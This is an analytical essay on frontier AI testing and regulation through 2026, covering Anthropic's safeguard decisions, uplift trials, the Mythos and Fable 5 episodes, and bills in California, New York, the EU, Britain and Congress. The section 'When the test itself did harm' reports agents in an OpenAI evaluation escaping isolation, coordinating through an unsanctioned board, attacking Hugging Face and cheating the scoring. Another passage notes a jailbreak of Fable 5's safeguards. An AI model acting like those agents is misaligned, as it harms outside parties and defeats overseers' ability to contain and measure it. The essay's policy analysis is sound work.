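Anthropic's most direct test was a planning exercise, described in the system card, the safety document it published with Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, 2.53 times as much. By Anthropic's analysis, a ratio of up to 2.8 kept the risk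 acceptable, and 5 or more added significant risk.

Opus 4 was therefore below the lower threshold, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out the danger. The groups were too small to reliably separate an acceptable result from an alarming one. Each average had a margin of 13 points either way, so the ratio would be 1.3 if the true averages were 38% and 50%, and above 6 if they were 12% and 76%.

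The other tests gave conflicting results. On one long virology task, the model scored 83%, above the 80% at which Anthropic would treat the ability as present. On a second, it scored 72%, in a middle range that required more testing. But it beat human experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than older Claude models and far below the threshold of 27.

Anthropic's policy required the stricter safeguards if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic acknowledged in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it still didn't know whether Opus 4 needed them. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. For this decision, at least, the burden of proof was on the developer, and Anthropic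 acted before anyone had used the model to hurt people.

The restriction was narrow. Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block help with these weapons. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Customers could still buy the model and use it for almost everything else.

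### The laboratory trial

A good written plan doesn't show that a novice could carry it out. Anthropic later said that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn more, but didn't name the trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum, which brings together major AI developers, helped fund it. Luca Righetti of METR, a senior author of the paper, had called for tests that would unambiguously persuade policymakers.

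The trial had 153 participants with very little laboratory experience, who worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Their five tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus they worked with is not known to cause disease. They had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and nobody taught them the techniques.

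The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people finished that the trial couldn't settle much, although the result looks like good news. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

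Other measures suggested that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% of people completed the cell culture task, compared with 55% of those without AI, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of completing a typical one by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered that chance somewhat, had no effect or more than doubled it.

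The top of that range is below Anthropic's lower bar of 2.8, but Anthropic set that bar for written plans. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case. Many participants made limited use of the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Computer-based tests gave a much more alarming result than the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. A legislator might want immediate restrictions after seeing only this study, but might not after seeing only the laboratory trial.

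The laboratory result was also out of date when it appeared. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a personal account by one of the researchers, companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. The study cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The researcher suggested running such trials about twice a year, and advised companies to build safeguards before a trial showed they were needed, because recent classifiers had probably taken months to develop. He limited this proposal to releases that a company can later reverse or tighten, which excludes open-weight models.

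According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the range of forecasters' estimates of biological risk narrowed notably after they learned the trial's results and saw one another's forecasts. Supporters of testing had hoped for this kind of consensus, though it came from a small group who had agreed to study the question.

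### The zone of ambiguity

On 24 February 2026, six days after the date on Hong and colleagues' paper, Anthropic replaced its safety policy. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which tests can't show whether a model's risk is low or high. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe. But passing those tests didn't prove that the models were dangerous, and slower studies finished only after better models had come out.

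Uncertainty was enough for Anthropic to restrict its own model, but it was a weak argument for asking anyone else to do the same. Anthropic had hoped to use evidence that a model had reached a threshold to persuade governments and competitors to act too. This had mostly not happened, and Anthropic partly blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness and economic growth over safety.

Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, went further in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that parts of METR's 2023 proposal, which he had helped develop, had "overestimated how well capability evaluations would inform the world" about AI risk. METR had imagined a developer that knew its work was no longer safe and told the government so. Karnofsky now thought it was a mistake to expect a single "risk line" that models would cross early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk,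 but late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance. More than nine months after the Opus 4 decision, he said, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high.

He did think the policy had changed Anthropic's behaviour. Making a model hard to misuse required work from teams with different managers and priorities, and he believed the company would not have managed it without something like the policy. He was unsure whether protecting against this danger had been worth so much effort.

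The new policy kept the ASL-3 safeguards but dropped the commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't make a more capable model safe enough. Karnofsky said the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the necessary security by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He opposed Anthropic doing this alone. He expected other people to mostly see a pause as crying wolf as long as the evidence was ambiguous.

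Williams and Freund, two researchers at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gave their own views on the change in a post, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They wrote that their first reaction was rather negative, because dropping the pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They also feared that the 11 other companies with similar policies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. They became more positive as they studied the new policy, mainly because they thought its risk reports and public list of safety goals would make Anthropic more transparent. They also worried less than some others about losing the pause, because they had never thought one likely and the old policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them.

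Williams and Freund also saw a problem with Anthropic's old policy that its critics had mostly missed. If declaring that a model has reached a threshold forces a company to pause, the company has a strong incentive not to declare it. The new policy instead requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months. Williams and Freund thought this was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, but they complained that Anthropic would still largely be judging itself.

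Anthropic's record also supports a less generous conclusion. The company kept its commitment when the safeguards were manageable, and rewrote the policy before it reached the level at which the required safeguards might have stopped its work. Karnofsky denied that a high risk from current models had prompted the change, and there is no good reason to doubt him. But the change still removed the pause, which some people may have counted on, before it had been tested.

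In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons, though not new ones, and applied the same ASL-3 protections it had adopted in 2025.

### Mythos

The next alarming result was much easier to check. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious and previously unknown software flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in widely used video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

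Anthropic sent its findings to the software's maintainers, who could examine the code themselves, so outsiders didn't have to trust the company's interpretation of a score. It publicly described only flaws that the maintainers had already fixed. For many others, it published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the details, so that it could later prove what it had found without helping attackers in the meantime.

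Finding flaws didn't prove that Mythos could be used to attack a well-defended bank successfully, and nobody knew how soon other developers would have similar models. Without waiting for an attack, Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems first.

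By June those partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. This brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Checking and repairing the flaws was now harder than finding them and took longer.

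Anthropic expected the restriction to help only briefly. It predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. It also said that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards good enough to make Mythos-level hacking abilities safe to offer to everyone.

A week later Anthropic released a new version of Mythos to the public as Fable 5. This was consistent with what it had said, because the public version withheld the hacking abilities. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fable 5 passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. In October Anthropic began offering stronger hacking abilities, in three tiers, to security professionals who passed its checks. In six months it had expanded access from about 50 organisations to a standing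 programme, without a general release of the full abilities.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government issued an export control order barring foreign nationals from using the model or Mythos 5, its version for trusted partners. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

The order followed an outside test in which researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that it had seen no evidence of a harmful result. It thought that if every company had to withdraw products over such narrow findings, new releases would essentially halt across the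 industry.

Anthropic then repeated the work with other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the marginal risk was close to zero. Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which was losing business every day the models were off. But Anthropic also said that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government had given no details of its concern in its letter.

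The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks proactively. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but interrupted harmless programming work more often. Bove (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

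This is the clearest case of a government restricting a model before harm, and it may well have been a false alarm. The two-week limit on GPT-5.6 that summer was milder, and De Mooy linked it to informal pressure from officials. Neither restriction was based on a published threshold. To help fill that gap, Anthropic has since proposed a scale that would rate methods of getting around safeguards by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easily others can find them.

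### When the test itself did harm

In July 2026, an OpenAI test of its agents' hacking skills hurt people outside the company. The test environments were supposed to be isolated, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

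Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, his summary of the report, that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. The scores were therefore a poor measure of the agents' skill. Their behaviour was much better evidence of what they could do, and of what they would do if nobody stopped them.

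Apollo Research had expected testing to reveal such failures under safer conditions, but the conditions at OpenAI weren't safe enough. The incident also supports Alfour's warning about danger during development. A law that applies only when a company releases a model would not have covered the incident.

Investigators had unusually good access afterwards. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They established much of what the agents did, but finding out why can take much longer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

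In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot". OpenAI's request for stronger Californian rules on testing and the federal advice on containing agents both came after the attack. Evaluators had been reporting since OpenAI's o1 in 2024 that models could scheme, but those reports had no comparable effect.

### Results that changed little

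The system card for Opus 4 also describes a test of practical virology knowledge on which human experts averaged 22.1%. Anthropic treated the test's threshold as reached when a model matched that score. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 had already passed it, but Anthropic released both under its ordinary safeguards and declared the test saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between models.

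This is defensible because Anthropic used the test to rule danger out. A high score only meant that it had to look at harder tests, and Sonnet 4 did worse on those than Opus 4. But a reader who saw only the threshold and the score would have expected consequences. If developers repeatedly retire tests once models pass them, their thresholds become harder to take seriously.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July and found that only Anthropic had reported a trial measuring how much its model helped people. Outsiders could not tell whether models from the other six, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, would have produced a similarly worrying result.

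Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Opus 4 and recommended that Anthropic not deploy it, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Anthropic released a later version, which Apollo hadn't tested. The advice may have influenced Anthropic, but Apollo had no power to delay the release and didn't check whether the problem was gone.

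### What made restriction more likely

Mythos's abilities were easy to demonstrate, which helped a great deal. Defenders and attackers find browser flaws in the same way, so Anthropic could show the dangerous ability itself without harming anyone. Bankers and officials who disagreed about AI could still agree that a 27-year-old flaw was real. For biological weapons, researchers could only measure substitutes, such as written plans and work with a harmless virus, and people could reasonably disagree about what these showed. Scheming is also hard to demonstrate, because a sceptic can blame the experiment's design.

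But ease of demonstration doesn't fully explain which results led to restrictions, since Anthropic restricted Opus 4 on ambiguous evidence and the government acted against Fable 5 on weak evidence. The burden a restriction imposed also mattered. Anthropic said ASL-3 had been affordable, and limiting Mythos let it work with some of the world's largest companies while keeping the model from attackers. The pause it abandoned would have damaged its business far more.

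Thresholds set in advance played a smaller part than supporters of if-then commitments had expected. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 because it couldn't show that Opus 4 was safely below a threshold. Mythos fits the if-then model even less well. Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic's February policy had removed its references to hacking, which had never been a formal category with its own threshold. Two months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's judgement was probably good, but another company with the same model would have been free to decide differently.

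The Mythos approach also works only when defenders can fix the weakness in time. A few months' delay let them fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools, but nobody can fix people's vulnerability to a new disease that quickly. For a pandemic weapon or a model that escapes control, a demonstration as convincing as Mythos's might have to cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent. The rule that Anthropic applied to Opus 4 suits these dangers better, because it takes effect when a developer can no longer show that the risk is low. But a company may keep the safeguards for years without learning whether it needed them.

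## Whether testing has led to binding law or taken its place

No law required Anthropic to restrict Opus 4 or Mythos. Supporters of testing had expected voluntary commitments to lead to such laws, perhaps as early as 2026. Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence believe testing has instead hindered such laws by taking the money, talent and political attention that a campaign for them needed.

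### What each account predicts

If testing leads to law, we would expect legislators to borrow its vocabulary and methods. A legislature that can call on experienced testers has less to invent, since its main job is to make companies cooperate with them. We would therefore expect places with good testers to legislate sooner or write better laws, and legal duties to get stricter as tests improve.

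If testing takes the place of law, we would expect governments with testing institutes to legislate more slowly than those without. We would also expect ministers to cite the institute when they explain why they have no bill, and companies to offer tests when legislators propose something stronger. Any law that does pass would be likely to require little that companies weren't already doing.

A law that only writes company practice into statute fits both the view that testing has led to binding law and the view that it has taken its place. Better evidence would be whether a law goes further than companies had volunteered, and whether anyone used testing to defeat or delay a stronger rule. Even that evidence can't settle the question, because nobody can know what Britain would have done without a testing institute.

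The claim about wasted effort is also hard to check without knowing how advocates divide their budgets. At least one group has worked on both testing and legislation. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the survival of the US testing centre in 2025, and a year later was running advertisements against a federal ban on state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

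### California and New York

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom sought advice from a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had signed the 2024 call for evidence-based policy. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, outside risk assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Senator Wiener drew on the report to write SB 53, which Newsom signed that September and which took effect in January 2026.

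SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and what thresholds they use. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

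The state lets each developer decide what its framework contains, as Transformer had recommended and as Anthropic had asked in its letter on SB 1047. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote, so a developer can comply by disclosing that no outsider tested its model.

SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. California can punish a developer for violating its framework, but the law lets the developer change that framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Even if Anthropic's commitment had been part of a framework that California could enforce, the company could have removed the commitment before breaking it.

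SB 53 went beyond existing practice in at least one way, by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Officials may therefore learn of a danger before a model is released. On balance, California's experience supports the view that testing leads to law, though this law only requires companies to provide information and doesn't limit what they may build.

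New York's legislature tried to set such a limit. In June 2025 it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, but only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The final law keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It takes effect in January 2027.

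The crowding-out account fits this case better, because California's disclosure law gave Hochul and the industry a ready-made alternative to a stricter rule that legislators had already passed. But without that alternative, Hochul might have vetoed RAISE altogether, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047.

### Europe's compulsory evaluations

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before METR or any government testing institute existed, so testing can't explain why the European Union legislated. Testing has more to do with what the law now requires. Negotiators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The final act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training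 used more than 10²⁵ operations.

The EU spelled out the vague term "state of the art" in a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio was one of the experts who led the work on its safety chapter. A developer that signs the chapter agrees to set risk levels in advance and to test for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The developer then sends a report to the European Commission's AI Office.

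Much of this is an if-then commitment in legal form, and the drafters could write it because companies and testers had spent two years working out what such commitments should contain. Developers don't have to sign the code, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Few test results elsewhere are backed by comparable legal powers. But developers still judge first whether their own models are acceptable, and they don't need the Commission's approval before a release. Four months of enforcement is too little to show how willing the Commission will be to overrule them.

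### Britain's institute without a statute

Britain has had a respected testing institute since 2023 and still has no AI statute. Sunak presented the institute as a way for the government to act while it learned enough to legislate, which fits the view that testing crowds out law. Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but it has not passed them.

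A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out different priorities on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office. He warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British bill.

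Britain's delay began with an argument about testing but has continued for other reasons. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had put off their bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. Burnham's reason for waiting is the need for international agreement. Neither reason depends on having a testing institute. Nor does having an institute have to delay a law. South Korea opened one in November 2024 and passed a general AI law the next month.

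The institute may still have made waiting easier for ministers, who can point to its skilled staff and early access to new models when accused of doing nothing. But Burnham's warning about self-improving AI makes the delay harder to defend, because an international agreement among rivals could take years.

### The federal proposals of 2026

The US Congress has not given the country's own testing centre permanent legal standing or required companies to use it. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which would make the centre permanent, passed a Senate committee by voice vote in 2024 but went no further. Four senators from both parties reintroduced it in February 2026, MeriTalk reported. It would have the centre write voluntary standards. If mild testing bills crowded out strong ones, we would expect Congress to have passed a bill like this by now.

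Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which was introduced that September and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that refused to take part couldn't release its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day it broke the law. The bill gives the department no power to block a model that does badly. The department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the test results, with recommendations on licensing, and Congress would then decide on limits.

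In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would make large developers hire auditors licensed by CAISI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the draft would also write CAISI into law and give it $100 million a year for three years, about ten times its current funding. In exchange, states would lose for three years the power to regulate the development of AI models. Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would replace the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal standards. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that this would be a "generational mistake".

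Congress would have used a law about testing to remove other laws about testing. That would be progress only if the federal law were stronger than the ones it removed. Obernolte and Trahan's shorter successor, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is stronger than SB 53 in several ways. They introduced it on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

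The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow it. The top tier begins at $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue. Companies in that tier must hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough, with a report at least every six months. The verifier would also examine models that the company uses only internally.

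*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, called it "still a visibility bill at heart", but one with "a big stick attached". A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with fresh findings. Breaking an order could bring a fine of $10 million a day.

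The bill doesn't count it as a catastrophic risk if a model gives out information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than another general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore couldn't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same advice. This avoids the problem of a series of models that each add a little risk and together add a lot.

In other ways the bill has the same weaknesses as earlier proposals. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below its cut-off, which officials could raise but not lower. The bill also treats a risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of each. Verifiers would therefore have to make the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor consider too unreliable for policy.

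Two other House bills focus on government testers. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, introduced in August, would have CAISI test how well models can do AI research on their own and let it ask companies how much of their development work AI now does. Its Democratic sponsor, George Whitesides, said Washington was "flying blind", but his Republican co-sponsor's office stressed that companies could still decline to take part, as MeriTalk reported. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler and referred to two committees, would make developers give the NSA access to their models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to look for abilities that would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk, developers would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations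 before releasing the model.

Companies have written proposals too. OpenAI's proposal would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI couldn't block the model and that the developer could release it if CAISI didn't finish the evaluation in time.

Anthropic's position has changed several times. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported that Amodei asked Congress for a national transparency standard in June 2025. A year later, according to Quartz (2026), the company called for compulsory independent tests and for government power to block or delay releases that posed catastrophic risks. But on 16 October Politico published a weaker, confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to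 revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reported that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Amodei's plan of 30 November is stricter on these points. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed outsiders would run the tests, and that states could pass tougher laws than the federal one. Developers that followed the rules would still be liable for harm. Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself. The text a company gives to legislators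 is usually better evidence of what it will accept than an essay by its chief executive, so the revised bill will be more informative than the plan.

| Proposal | Who tests, and must developers take part? | Who could stop a release? | What happens by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy; compulsory | Nobody, once the developer takes part | Release goes ahead whatever the result |
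| Great American AI Act draft | Auditors licensed by CAISI; compulsory for large developers | No such power among its main provisions | Release goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers; compulsory for the largest developers | Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Release goes ahead unless the Secretary acts |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | CAISI; voluntary | Nobody | Release goes ahead |
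| American AI Security Act | NSA; compulsory | NSA, in effect, through its recommendations | Release goes ahead if the government misses its deadline |
| OpenAI's framework | CAISI; compulsory | Not the evaluator | Release goes ahead if CAISI misses its deadline |
| Anthropic's October draft | Outside evaluators, who need no licence | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk | Release goes ahead unless the court acts |
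| Amodei's November plan | Government agencies or licensed outsiders; compulsory | The government, if safeguards don't keep up with abilities | A wait before a much stronger model helps build the next |

None of the bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Compulsory testing has become a common position, but almost every proposal would let the developer go ahead unless someone else acts to stop it. Deadlines make this more important, because an agency might not finish its review in time. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that OpenAI's proposed review would bind companies "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI has been short of money and permanent leaders, so an administration that disliked the law could weaken it by leaving the centre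 understaffed. Without a deadline, though, an agency could block a model by being slow, as Sacks feared would happen under Trump's order.

The American AI Security Act would work much like the US drug law of 1938, which let a company go ahead if the government didn't object in time. Under that law, Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly telling the manufacturer that its application was incomplete. The AI bill would need a similar provision for developers that supplied poor information, or the 60-day limit might run out before the NSA had what it needed.

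### Whether anything stronger is attainable

Karnofsky supported conditional limits in 2023 largely because he saw no broad coalition for stronger ones. Anthropic held a similar view for much longer. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that transparency laws and similar measures were not enough, but had "felt like all that was possible" until evidence such as Mythos appeared.

Public opinion now leaves room for laws that require more than disclosure. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. Those adults might not support a particular bill, or might stop supporting it if they expected it to eliminate jobs or help China. Their concern may also be too weak to change how they vote.

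Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring safety did well, so legislators now have less reason to fear the industry's money. Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

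The bill would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. In September he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But his administration is not fully united. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* described Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as pushing for stricter controls on models like Mythos during the dispute over the executive order.

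Some senior Republicans in Congress have also been willing to negotiate. Semafor reported in September that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and Senator Ted Cruz were working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks, and that its sources thought no other bill had a chance before 2027. Newsquawk (2026) later relayed a report by Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, that disagreements with Anthropic had put the bill on hold. Anthropic could have objected because the bill was too weak or too strict, so the delay alone is poor evidence that the company was resisting regulation. But it does show how much influence a developer can have over a law about its own models.

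Voluntary testing therefore no longer looks like the most anyone can get. Members of both parties have sponsored bills to make testing compulsory, and the FRONTIER Act would let a cabinet secretary suspend a model. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with Amodei's September call for slower development. An advocate who asked only for voluntary tests in 2027 would be asking for less than some of the companies have offered.

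It is still plausible that a ban is politically out of reach. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed permanently outlawing superintelligent AI, and Casar responded to Amodei's plan by saying, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Amodei called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported. No Republican leader supports such a ban, and it would face the same veto. Leahy and Gabe might reply that safety advocates spent three years telling politicians that a milder policy was reasonable. The politics of 2026 can't show whether a stricter policy was feasible in 2023, because advocates then had neither Mythos nor a real attack to point to.

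### Test results, incidents and alarm

Politicians had several reasons to propose laws in 2026, and test results were only one of them. The order of events helps to tell these reasons apart.

The laws in California, New York and the European Union all came before Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face. Legislators didn't need a dramatic incident to pass testing and disclosure rules. They relied on expert reports, methods that companies and evaluators had already tried, and general worry about where AI was heading.

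Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking abilities before anyone had used the model in an attack. LawAI recounts that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state laws, and that Trahan gave those abilities as a reason for joining him. The demonstration helped persuade a legislator to act, as Apollo Research had hoped in 2023 that such demonstrations would.

The Hugging Face attack added urgency in July. On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to maintain ways to shut their systems down. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presented the bill as a response to the attack. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day. In the press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight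 of Advanced AI* (2026), co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. But most of the FRONTIER Act's provisions came from the draft Obernolte and Trahan had published in June, so the attack can't explain much of its content.

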